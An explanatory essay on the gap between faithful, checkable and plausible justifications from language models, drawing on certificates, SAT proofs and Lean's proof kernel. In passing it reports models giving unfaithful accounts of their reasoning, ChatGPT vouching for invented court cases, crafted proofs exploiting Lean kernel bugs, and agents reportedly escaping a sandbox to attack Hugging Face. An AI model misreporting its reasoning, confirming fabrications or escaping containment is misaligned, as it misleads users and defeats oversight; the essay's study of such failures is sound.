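# Why a checkable justification need not describe how an AI reached its conclusion

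## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, checkable or plausible

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons along with their answers. People read those reasons as an account of how the model reached the answer, or as grounds for believing the answer is right. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced the answer. It is *checkable* if a reader can use it to confirm the answer without trusting the model. An explanation can have either property without the other, and it can sound convincing with neither.

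Suppose somebody asks a model whether 8051 is prime. The model answers that it is not, because 8051 = 83 × 97, and adds that it found the factors by noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7². The factoring problem comes from a school mathematics contest around 1960. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls that he had five minutes to solve it. He spent a couple of them looking for a trick, then tried divisors one at a time and ran out of time. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, a difference of two squares, which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

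Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that the product is 8051, so 8051 isn't prime. The same check would have caught a mistake such as 89 × 91, which is 8099. But it doesn't show whether the model found the factors by using the squares, as it said. The model might have tried the primes in order until it reached 83, which is the 23rd, or it might have picked up the factorization from its training text. It could then easily have made up the story about the squares. As Pomerance points out, every odd composite number is a difference of two squares, and anyone who already has the factors can work out the squares from them. Half the sum of 83 and 97 is 90, and half their difference is 7. The model's claim that it found the factors by noticing that 8051 = 90² − 7² may therefore be false even though the equation is true.

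### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They took both terms from earlier work, and later papers keep returning to their distinction. They objected that many researchers conflated the two or never said which one they were measuring.

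Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation nobody finds convincing.

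They also describe an imaginary system that is useful but unfaithful. To explain its answers, it highlights random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their performance improves. The system is still unfaithful because every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model.

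So neither persuasiveness nor usefulness is good evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judges from measuring it, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation wouldn't need the explanation. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) later asked people to identify which steps in a model's written reasoning had causally influenced later steps, and compared their answers with measurements of what changed when the researchers altered the text. Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would have given 25%. Even on the questions where participants most agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time.

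Researchers can test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) gave a model the résumé of an applicant for a senior software job, and the model's answer was no. They then asked it for a small edit that would change the answer to yes, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. In a fresh session, with no record of the earlier exchange, they submitted the edited résumé and got a yes, so the implied explanation (the degree was the obstacle) passed. Many others failed. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits of this kind passed on film reviews but on none of the three other datasets. In hint experiments, which work on a similar principle, researchers plant a cue in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions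 it.

Passing the test shows that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour, not that it describes the computation. A perfect score is probably impossible. An explanation that a person can read is far smaller than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out and will be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies both points to a newer interpretability tool that describes a model's internals in ordinary words. A description of the model "deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The paper adds that any test of faithfulness must be one an explanation can fail. Some older methods produced the same explanation even after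 researchers had randomized the model's weights, so they explained nothing about the model.

### Checkable, and for whom

The imaginary highlighting system also shows why faithfulness and plausibility aren't the only properties that matter in an explanation. Its users did better, but they could never confirm an answer from the highlights. They relied on a correlation that the designer had built in. If the designer had swapped the rule so that commas marked the right answers, the same users would have done worse and had no way to see why. Someone checking 83 × 97 doesn't have to rely on a designer.

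The standard vocabulary has terms close to this third property, but no exact one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility, meaning whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. The highlighting system also has utility, so utility isn't the same as checkability. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, come closer. They argue that an explanation helps a person who is deciding with an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's prediction, and they contrast this with spelling out the AI's reasoning process. They also hold that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like, which makes factoring an unusually favorable example.

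A justification is checkable for a given reader or program if it lets that reader or program confirm a right answer and reject a wrong one without trusting whoever wrote it. Rejecting wrong answers matters because a reader who accepts everything also confirms every correct answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, state the two requirements separately, for a "prover" that writes solutions and a "verifier" that scores them between 0 and 1. Completeness requires that whenever the prover's solution to a problem x has the right answer, the verifier gives it a 1. Soundness requires that for every possible solution z′ with a wrong answer, the verifier's score v(x, z′) is 0. Neither condition involves the route, the process by which the prover actually reached its answer. Neither requires the prover to be right very often. A prover that gets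 half its problems wrong can still be checkable, because the verifier gives those wrong solutions a 0.

Whether a justification is checkable depends on who is checking it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a prover as verifiable to a particular verifier, on a particular range of problems, when no deceptive prover from the same family of models can fool that verifier. The result may change with a weaker verifier or a stronger deceptive prover.

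For human readers, whether something is checkable also depends on skill, time and tools. Working out 83 × 97 takes school arithmetic and half a minute. Pomerance mentions a 1984 plaque bearing the five prime factors of 2²⁵¹ − 1, a 76-digit number that a Cray computer had needed 32 hours to factor. Any modern phone can multiply the factors back together at once, but someone with a pencil would need much longer. Almost nobody but a specialist with a free afternoon can check a page of advanced algebraic geometry.

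Somebody also has to carry out the check. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the answer that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The answer was plausible, but a search of either database would have shown it to be false.

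Some researchers have abandoned faithfulness as a goal and design explanations to be checked instead. *TRUE* (2026) observes that written reasoning often rationalizes a decision after the fact, and redefines an explanation as a list of executable steps. It counts an explanation as trustworthy if an independent executor can reach the correct answer by following the steps without seeing the original problem. This is a sensible test when the correct answer is known, but it is weaker for a reader who doesn't know the answer, because an executor that never sees the problem can't tell whether the steps fit it.

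### Why text about a computation can differ from the computation

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the next one. A surrounding program appends the new token and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means "add to the end". A *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the text a model produces before its answer. Only this text carries information from one run to the next, and models that write a chain of thought first give better answers. But the text only has to contain what the next run will use, and doesn't have to record what the last run did.

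Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard in each interval. The board will fill up with intermediate results, but most of the mental work that produced them will never appear on it, and some of the marks may mean something to the writer that someone else would not guess. Their other example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs them to reach 42, yet nobody would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it computed 42. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well.

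Levy and colleagues conclude from this, without qualification, that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. That seems too strong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it, but can be "performative" when the answer is already fixed before the model finishes writing. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, finds that models use the written steps as external memory while also running other pathways in parallel, which the text may not show. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also accepts that later computation may ignore the trace. It proposes testing this case by case, by replacing the model's trace with a corrupted one, or with irrelevant text of the same length, and checking whether the answer changes.

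There is even less reason to assume that an explanation is faithful when a model gives it on request after answering. Sarkar argues that such an explanation cannot reflect the mechanism behind the answer, because the model produces it through another run of text prediction rather than by examining the first. Madsen and colleagues are less categorical. They argue that because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on or simulate whatever produced the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in a given case.

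### The four combinations

Faithfulness comes in degrees and checkability depends on the reader, so a yes-or-no table simplifies both. The table does show that all four combinations of the two occur.

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model works out √0.64 by way of √64 = 8, and researchers find that step inside it. The reader squares 0.8. | "I chose B because the prompt suggested B," when that is what happened. |
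| **Not faithful** | "8051 = 83 × 97; I noticed 90² − 7²," when the model found the factors some other way. | "I calculated the cosine and got this value," when no calculation took place. |

The square root and cosine examples come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which the company's researchers looked in the internal activity of its model Claude for the steps given in the model's explanations. They found the intermediate step for the square root of 0.64, but for the cosine of a large number they sometimes found no evidence of the calculation described in the explanation. A reader could still check the cosine with a calculator, but the explanation would contribute nothing to that check.

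The same research includes a real case similar to the 8051 story. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That is a good way to check the sum, but it isn't how Claude reached the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. The evidence is limited because, according to Anthropic, its research method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

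People tend to overlook the top right cell. "I chose B because the prompt suggested B" may be completely true, and it is useful because the reader learns that B has no support except the suggestion. But it doesn't help anyone find out whether B is correct. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same point about science. A faithful explanation describes what the model computes, but a claim about the phenomenon the model predicts needs further support.

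Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, hold that high-stakes decisions call for faithful explanations. They give a football example that also belongs in the bottom right. Asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence, a model picked option B, "plausible", and its explanation was that throw-ins are a common part of the game. When the researchers swapped the options, the model picked B again, which now read "implausible", and its explanation was that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Either explanation might convince a reader who doesn't follow football, but neither mentions the letter B, which the model chose both times.

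### Other uses of the word "faithful"

Researchers in neighbouring fields use "faithful" to mean different things. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, study the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language that a computer can process. They call a formal statement faithful if it preserves the meaning of the informal one. Kim and Lee have one model solve a problem and a second model rewrite the solution for a weaker reader, and they call the rewrite faithful if it ends in the same answer. Their rewrites did so on 99.8% of test problems, but that is no evidence that the rewritten steps resemble the first model's steps, let alone its computation. Because the word is ambiguous, Madsen and colleagues write "interpretability-faithfulness" to distinguish their subject from whether an explanation gets its facts about the world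 right.

From here on, we call an explanation "faithful" only if it correctly describes what in the model's computation produced the answer. If a formal statement departs from the meaning of its source, we say it has a *translation gap*. For a rewrite like Kim and Lee's, we say whether it keeps the final answer.

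## How a check can confirm an answer whatever produced it

The factors 83 and 97 are a *certificate* for the claim that 8051 isn't prime. A certificate comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure, called the checker, confirm it. Many other questions can be handled the same way. A source proposes an answer and a certificate, and the checker tests whether the certificate establishes the answer. The user relies only on the checker's result, so they need to trust the checker but not the source. It makes no difference whether the source worked the answer out or guessed it.

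### Programs that return a certificate

Computer scientists developed this idea for ordinary software, whose users can rarely tell whether a bug has made an answer wrong. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that a program for a complex task should return every answer with a certificate, which they also call a "witness". Mehlhorn and his coauthor Näher had come to this view after a bug turned up in LEDA, their library of algorithms.

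The first example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether every point can be colored red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. A certifying program also supplies the coloring itself for a yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines for a no. Such a loop rules out a coloring because the colors would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of lines (a triangle is the smallest case). The user doesn't need to know why every graph without such a coloring contains an odd loop. That theorem is harder to prove and matters only to whoever writes the program.

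Write x for the question, y for the answer, w for the certificate, and C(x, y, w) = 1 when the checker accepts. For certificates, the soundness and completeness that Kim and Lee ask of a verifier take this form:

- Soundness: for every x, y and w, if C(x, y, w) = 1, then y is a correct answer to x.
- Completeness: for every x and every correct answer y to it, some w exists with C(x, y, w) = 1.

Soundness covers every possible w, including gibberish and strings written to deceive the user, so the user can ignore the source. Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists, not that the source will find it, so a rejection does not show that the answer is wrong. For example, if a model's output is that 8051 is composite because it equals 89 × 91, the answer is right, but the checker should reject the certificate because 89 × 91 is 8099.

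McConnell and colleagues also require an easy proof that an accepted certificate establishes the answer. A full record of the program's computation therefore doesn't qualify on its own. A checker could easily confirm that the record shows the program starting from x and ending at y, but the user would still have to know that the program is correct, which was the original difficulty. So the record doesn't make the answer checkable, even though it is about as faithful as an explanation can get. It would become a certificate if someone added a formal proof that the program is correct on every input, but McConnell and colleagues concede that this is impractical, because people mostly want certificates where such a proof isn't feasible.

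Certificates can also require a lot of computation. For some problems, the check takes almost no computation compared with finding the answer. But a program that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines runs 2 to 10 times slower when it must also certify its answer. For testing whether a network stays in one piece after losing any two of its points, the best certifying method known in 2010 was much slower on large networks than the best ordinary one.

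The checker may have bugs too, but it is usually far simpler than the program whose answers it tests, so people can examine it more thoroughly. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues have formally verified checkers from LEDA, but that verifying complex algorithms in reasonable time remains hard.

### Proving that no solution exists

How long a certificate has to be can depend on whether the answer is yes or no. A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a whole formula true. Take the formula

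(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must hold. Suppose a source claims that the formula has a solution and offers x true, y false, z true. Then (x or y) holds because x is true, (not x or z) holds because z is true, and (not y or not z) holds because y is false. All the clauses hold, so the formula has a solution, as claimed.

McConnell and colleagues describe a solver that only tries random assignments until one satisfies the formula. The method uses no insight, but a yes answer is certain because it comes with the assignment, which can be checked against the formula. If the formula has no solution, the solver runs forever.

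Now add two clauses, (not x or y) and (x or not y), which together force x and y to have the same value. The longer formula has no solution, and no single assignment can show this. Someone could prove it by listing all eight assignments and pointing to a clause that each one makes false. But the list doubles in length with every new variable, so for a hundred variables it would have about 10³⁰ lines.

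Modern solvers produce a shorter proof. A solver picks a value for a variable and works out which other values that choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that forbids the combination of values that caused it. It writes each added clause to a file, which ends with the empty clause, a clause that nothing can make true. A separate program then checks the file line by line. For each line, it assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced values until an earlier clause fails, which shows that the new clause must hold.

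The formula above needs only two lines. The first is the clause (x). If x were false, (x or y) would force y to be true, and (x or not y) would fail, so x must be true. The second is the empty clause. With x true, (not x or y) makes y true and (not x or z) makes z true, so (not y or not z) fails. The file doesn't show why the solver started with x or how many dead ends it tried, and the check doesn't depend on either. Such files can become enormous for hard formulas, and nobody has found a kind of certificate for unsatisfiability that is always short.

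A source that has searched for a while and found nothing has no certificate. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that applies this distinction when testing optimization models, which state a planning problem as variables, constraints and a goal. A language model writes one, and the system tries to match its variables with those of a reference version so that it can compare the two. If the system finds no match, it records "unknown" and never "false", because a match may exist outside the range it searched.

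### The kernel that checks Lean proofs

A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if its author writes it in enough detail for a program to test every step. Lean is a language for writing such *formal proofs*, and its *kernel* is the small program that tests them. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, explains how the kernel works. In Lean's logic, a theorem is a "type", roughly a description, and a proof is an expression that should fit it. The kernel works out the expression's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the theorem the author stated.

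Mathematicians seldom write these expressions by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps. A tactic can be complicated and full of bugs, but this does no harm because it has to produce an expression that the kernel can check. The guide calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Anyone who wants to believe a proof can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the kernel. The same is true when a language model writes the proof in Lean.

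A check by the kernel alone isn't quite enough. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, and treats it as an axiom that proves anything. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, points out that a program could fill every gap with "sorry" and the kernel would accept the result. His system therefore also lists the axioms behind each proof and rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside Lean's standard three.

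The kernel is small enough that several outsiders have written independent versions. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents one written in Lean itself, and argues that ordinary testing is a weak defense against soundness bugs because they are rare and tend to be where the developer didn't think to look. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, runs such checkers on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject. Putting soundness ahead of completeness seems right, because accepting an invalid proof leaves people believing something false, whereas rejecting a valid one makes some extra work for its author.

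Soundness bugs do occur in practice. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another. The Lean Language Reference records further fixes, one of them made after a report from OpenAI. In one case, an independent checker had also accepted the bogus proof. These exploits were deliberately crafted, and an honest mistake would be unlikely to reproduce them. They still count as soundness failures because soundness must hold for every possible certificate.

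How much checking a proof needs therefore depends on whether its author might be attacking the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends that users check such proofs by writing the theorem's statement in a trusted file, building the proof in a sealed-off environment, and running it through more than one checker. Even then, the user relies on Lean's logic being sound, on the checkers not all sharing a bug, and on the formal statement meaning what the user intended, which the kernel can't check.

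### When the source is a language model

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, make this argument for language models. They divide a system that proves theorems in Lean into a "statistical proposer", the model, which generates candidate proofs using probabilities it has computed from past proofs, and a "deductive verifier", the kernel. Whether a text p is a proof of a sentence σ is a mathematical question. The function Prf(p, σ) is 1 if p is a proof of σ and 0 if it isn't, and the verifier can compute this value "whatever the proposer did". So a proof can be correct even if the model's probabilities were poor.

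Kim and Kang extend the argument to programs. Their function Test(e, u, v, s) is 1 if program e, run on input u, returns v within s steps, and we can check this by running the program. But a run only shows what the program does on one input, not whether it will do what its user wants on the next.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a companion paper by Kang and Kim (2026), takes up that gap. One example is enough to prove a claim that something exists, such as "this sentence has a proof" or "this program has a security hole". A claim that no failure exists covers every input, so passed tests don't establish it unless they cover every input too. Kang and Kim prove that a better model can't remove this difference. Suppose a system checks candidates from a model, answers yes if one passes, and answers no if its budget runs out first. Every yes it gives is correct. But if the class of problems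 is undecidable, meaning that no program can sort all its cases correctly, the system will wrongly answer no infinitely often, however good the model is. A better model does find more of the existing answers within a given budget.

A proof can still serve as a certificate for a claim about all inputs. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant. This is a property that holds when the program starts, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the failure. All three conditions can be established from the program's code without running it. The search for an invariant may fail, but if it succeeds, the proof covers infinitely many inputs at once.

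Kim and Kang hold that no such verifier exists for empirical learning, by which they mean estimating a true probability from data. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7. It may rain whether the true probability is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so tomorrow's weather can't settle whether the model was right. A mathematical definition can't settle it either, because the value depends on the world. In place of a verifier, they require the machine to derive from its recorded data that its estimates will converge on the truth, without assuming anything about how the data arose. They show this is possible for the probability of a sentence within an ideal, finite collection of everything people have said. No real machine has such a collection, so the substitute helps little in practice.

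Their negative claim seems right for any single estimate, but people can still gather evidence about probabilities. If it rained on only 400 of the 1,000 days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, something is wrong with the forecaster. That record is evidence about the forecaster, but it doesn't confirm or refute any particular forecast.

### From full checks to none

Most answers that people want from an AI fall somewhere between a theorem and tomorrow's weather.

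| Check | Example | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A certificate, or a formal proof | The answer as stated, if the checker is sound |
| Partial, by a rule | The digits of a product add up as they should | The answer has none of the errors that the rule detects |
| Partial, by tests | A program gives the right output on chosen inputs | The program works on those inputs |
| Partial, by sample | A reader looks up 20 of 200 citations | Errors are probably not very common |
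| None when the decision is due | A forecast, or a judgment of taste | |

McConnell and colleagues trace partial checks on multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Casting out nines, the version schools used to teach, adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. To check that 83 times 97 is 8051, 83 becomes 2 and 97 becomes 7. Multiplying 2 by 7 gives 14, which becomes 5. The answer passes because 8051 also becomes 5. A wrong product picked at random passes about one time in nine. This is the check's *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers it lets through. But any rearrangement of the digits of 8051, such as 8015, also becomes 5, so the check never catches swapped digits. A false-acceptance rate therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes the source makes, whereas soundness holds whatever the source does. The probability that an answer is true after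 it passes such a check also depends on more than the check.

Tests have the same weakness. Zhu and Xu gave three language models 346 tasks each in writing optimization models. The crudest test is whether the resulting code runs. Among the programs that did run, Zhu and Xu could prove that 49, 35 and 25 respectively differed from the reference in a way that mattered, such as allowing different solutions. More careful testing still leaves some cases untested. Kang and Kim give the example of the sandbox that OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026 before attacking the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

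A spot check is more likely to find an error when there are more of them. If 10 of 200 citations are false, a reader who looks up 20 at random will miss all ten about one time in three. If a 200-step proof has one bad step, a reader who checks 20 steps at random will miss it nine times in ten, and that one step is enough to invalidate the proof.

Many answers also combine parts that people have checked to different degrees. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose grading AI-assisted mathematics by how well people have verified it, however the solution arose. Their grades for reasoning run from no complete check, through checks by its authors and by an outside expert, to formal proof. A separate scale for computations runs from ordinary numerical evidence to an exact certificate that somebody else has reproduced. The whole answer is only as well verified as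 its least verified essential part. A theorem that rests on a flawless computation may still be in doubt because nobody has checked the argument that reduces the theorem to that computation.

In Koomullil's patent system, a machine-learning component scores how well each element of a patent claim matches a product, and Lean then certifies part of the arithmetic that combines the scores into an overall coverage figure. Koomullil compares this to a verified calculator, which guarantees the sum but not the numbers that the user typed in. A lawyer who relies on a certified coverage figure is therefore still relying on the model's unverified match scores.

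Some answers can't be checked when they are needed. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but too late for the person who had to act on it. A judgment that one poem is better than another has no outcome to check it against. A model can give ten good reasons for preferring the first poem, and a reader may find them persuasive, but no procedure would have rejected ten equally good reasons for the second.

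## Whether the origin of an answer still counts after its justification is checked

Philosophers of science, thinking mostly of human scientists, have argued since at least the 1930s about a version of the view that an answer's source stops mattering once the answer passes a check. The view is correct when the check is sound. But most answers get weaker checks, and then how likely a passing answer is to be true still depends on its source and on how that source chose which evidence to show.

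### Discovery and justification

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, called the finding of a result the *context of discovery* and its defense the *context of justification*, which are now the usual names for this philosophical distinction. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, notes that the idea is older than the names. Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague, wanders, and skips steps that a complete argument needs. He concluded that no theory of knowledge could both describe such thinking accurately and be logically complete, so he left the description to psychology. He wanted philosophers to study a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps that could have led from the same starting point to the same conclusion. His example is a mathematician whose published proof may look nothing like the way he found the theorem.

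Reichenbach thought it was never fair to object to a reconstruction of someone's reasoning on the grounds that nobody had actually thought that way, though he wanted the reconstruction to express what the thinker had meant. Karl Popper separated an idea's origin from its justification more sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes him as saying that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge.

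Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is a good rational reconstruction, but the user asked how Claude got the answer. Mathematicians who publish a tidy proof don't usually claim they found the theorem that way.

The distinction also underlies the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a statement's origin as automatically relevant to whether it is true. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, illustrates it with the chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Another example is rejecting the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. Mizrahi cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach, a refugee from Nazi Germany, wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for a difference between "Jewish" and "Aryan"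 science.

Trusting a belief because of its origin isn't always a fallacy. For example, it's reasonable to believe a temperature reading because it came from a good thermometer. Mizrahi accepts that origins can bear on truth, but says that anyone who relies on an origin should offer it as part of the justification, so that others can judge it like any other evidence. Dreams would fail that test because they aren't a reliable way to find out about molecules.

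### Opaque models in science

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Anyone with access to a network can read every number in it, but usually nobody can say what rule those numbers amount to. Several philosophers had worried that scientists couldn't justify results from such an opaque system. Duede replies that scientists often use the network's output only to decide what to investigate, then justify whatever they find in the ordinary way.

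His clearest case concerns mathematical knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number that belongs to its algebraic description. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, but the network was right about 78% of the time, so there was probably a link to find. They then worked out which measurements most affected the network's error, and three stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the knot's slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. Some specially constructed knots broke their first guess, so they revised it and proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of a type called hyperbolic,

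|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two other measurements of the knot's geometry. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would still be true if the 78% had come from a programming error. Duede considers the objection that the mathematicians looked inside the network when they picked the three measurements. He answers that they could have found the same three by trying combinations of inputs, and that the proof doesn't depend on how they found them.

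Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. The researchers scored predictions by how often they ranked a place that had an aftershock above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities, one at a time, and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists hadn't considered these quantities relevant. Duede holds that the improved theory stands on its own merits because it agrees with first principles and predicts better than the old one.

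The origin of the answer matters more here than it did with the knots. The researchers tried a range of quantities and kept the ones that matched, and a theory chosen that way can fit partly by luck. Anyone judging it should want to know how well it fits earthquakes that weren't used to choose it.

Duede accepts that opacity matters when a network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure, or when someone bases a medical diagnosis on it. In such cases, a good track record gives the output some support, but he thinks most disciplines require more.

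Mizrahi turns this into a rule that scientists may use opaque systems for discovery but should keep them out of justification until somebody can explain how the systems work. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence but gives no theory of how the protein folds into that shape. He adds that "the computer said so" shouldn't count as a reason in science, and that scientists shouldn't dismiss an idea just because it came from a computer.

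Mizrahi goes too far when he writes that nobody can test or confirm an opaque system's outputs unless someone can say how the system works. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction. Mizrahi himself recommends testing ideas by established methods, wherever the ideas come from. His argument supports only the narrower claim that an output has not been tested just because the system produced it.

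The rule also works badly in some cases. A language model that writes a formal proof in Lean is producing a justification, so the rule, read literally, would forbid it. Yet the reader doesn't have to trust the model, because Lean's kernel checks every step. It seems better to ask what the reader has to trust than which context the model is working in.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that opaque AI systems can contribute to justification to some extent. Scientists already give some weight to speculative claims of obscure origin, he argues, for example when a speculation connects findings that had seemed unrelated. Human researchers are opaque too, and the reasons they give in publications may be after-the-fact justifications. Scientists handle this with external controls such as replication and reporting guidelines,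 and Peters thinks developers can apply similar controls to models. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands more transparency from a model than from a colleague. But such controls mostly show how often a system is right, and a reader may still need to know whether a particular answer is correct.

### When the test is a comparison

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn denied that we can separate the psychological process of having an idea from the logical process of justifying it. Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, argues that an idea's origin can matter even if we can separate them. Scientists accept a theory because it does better than its rivals on the available evidence. If their shared assumptions kept a rival from ever being thought of, rigorous testing of the other theories won't reveal that it is missing. Okruhlik adds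 that those assumptions also affect which data people ignore as insignificant.

The same thing can happen with a model. Suppose a doctor asks one for possible causes of a patient's symptoms, gets a list of five, and rules out four with careful tests. The remaining cause is only the best of those five. If the model tends to leave a certain disease off such lists, testing the five won't add it, so the doctor has reason to care where the list came from. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because 83 × 97 = 8051 shows that 8051 isn't prime without any need to compare it with other answers.

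A book review, *Biology and Society*, grants that Okruhlik's argument is partly right but questions how widely it applies, because many of her examples come from areas where the evidence was thin and people at the time already saw the theories as speculative. That is a reasonable doubt about how often the problem arises in biology, but it doesn't help the doctor, who should also get candidates from other sources. A second model may help less than expected if both models learned from much the same text.

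### How much the source matters after a pass

For a check that gives a yes or a no, we can calculate how much the source matters. Let p be the source's reliability, meaning the share of its answers to this kind of question that are right. Let s be the share of right answers that pass the check, and let f be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. Then sp of all the answers are right and pass, while f(1 − p) are wrong and pass. The probability that a passed answer is true is the first share divided by the total that pass:

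P(true given pass) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

A sound check never passes a wrong answer (f = 0). An answer that passes is therefore right with probability 1, however unreliable its source, as long as the source is sometimes right (p > 0) and the check passes some right answers.

For any other value of f, the formula still includes the source. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and all assume s = 0.95.

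| Source's reliability | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.94 |
| p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| p = 0.1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The middle column describes a check that most people would call good, since it makes the right decision 95% of the time on right and wrong answers alike. If a source with p = 0.1 gives 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 95 of those pass. Of the 900 wrong answers, 45 pass. So 140 answers pass, and almost a third of them are wrong.

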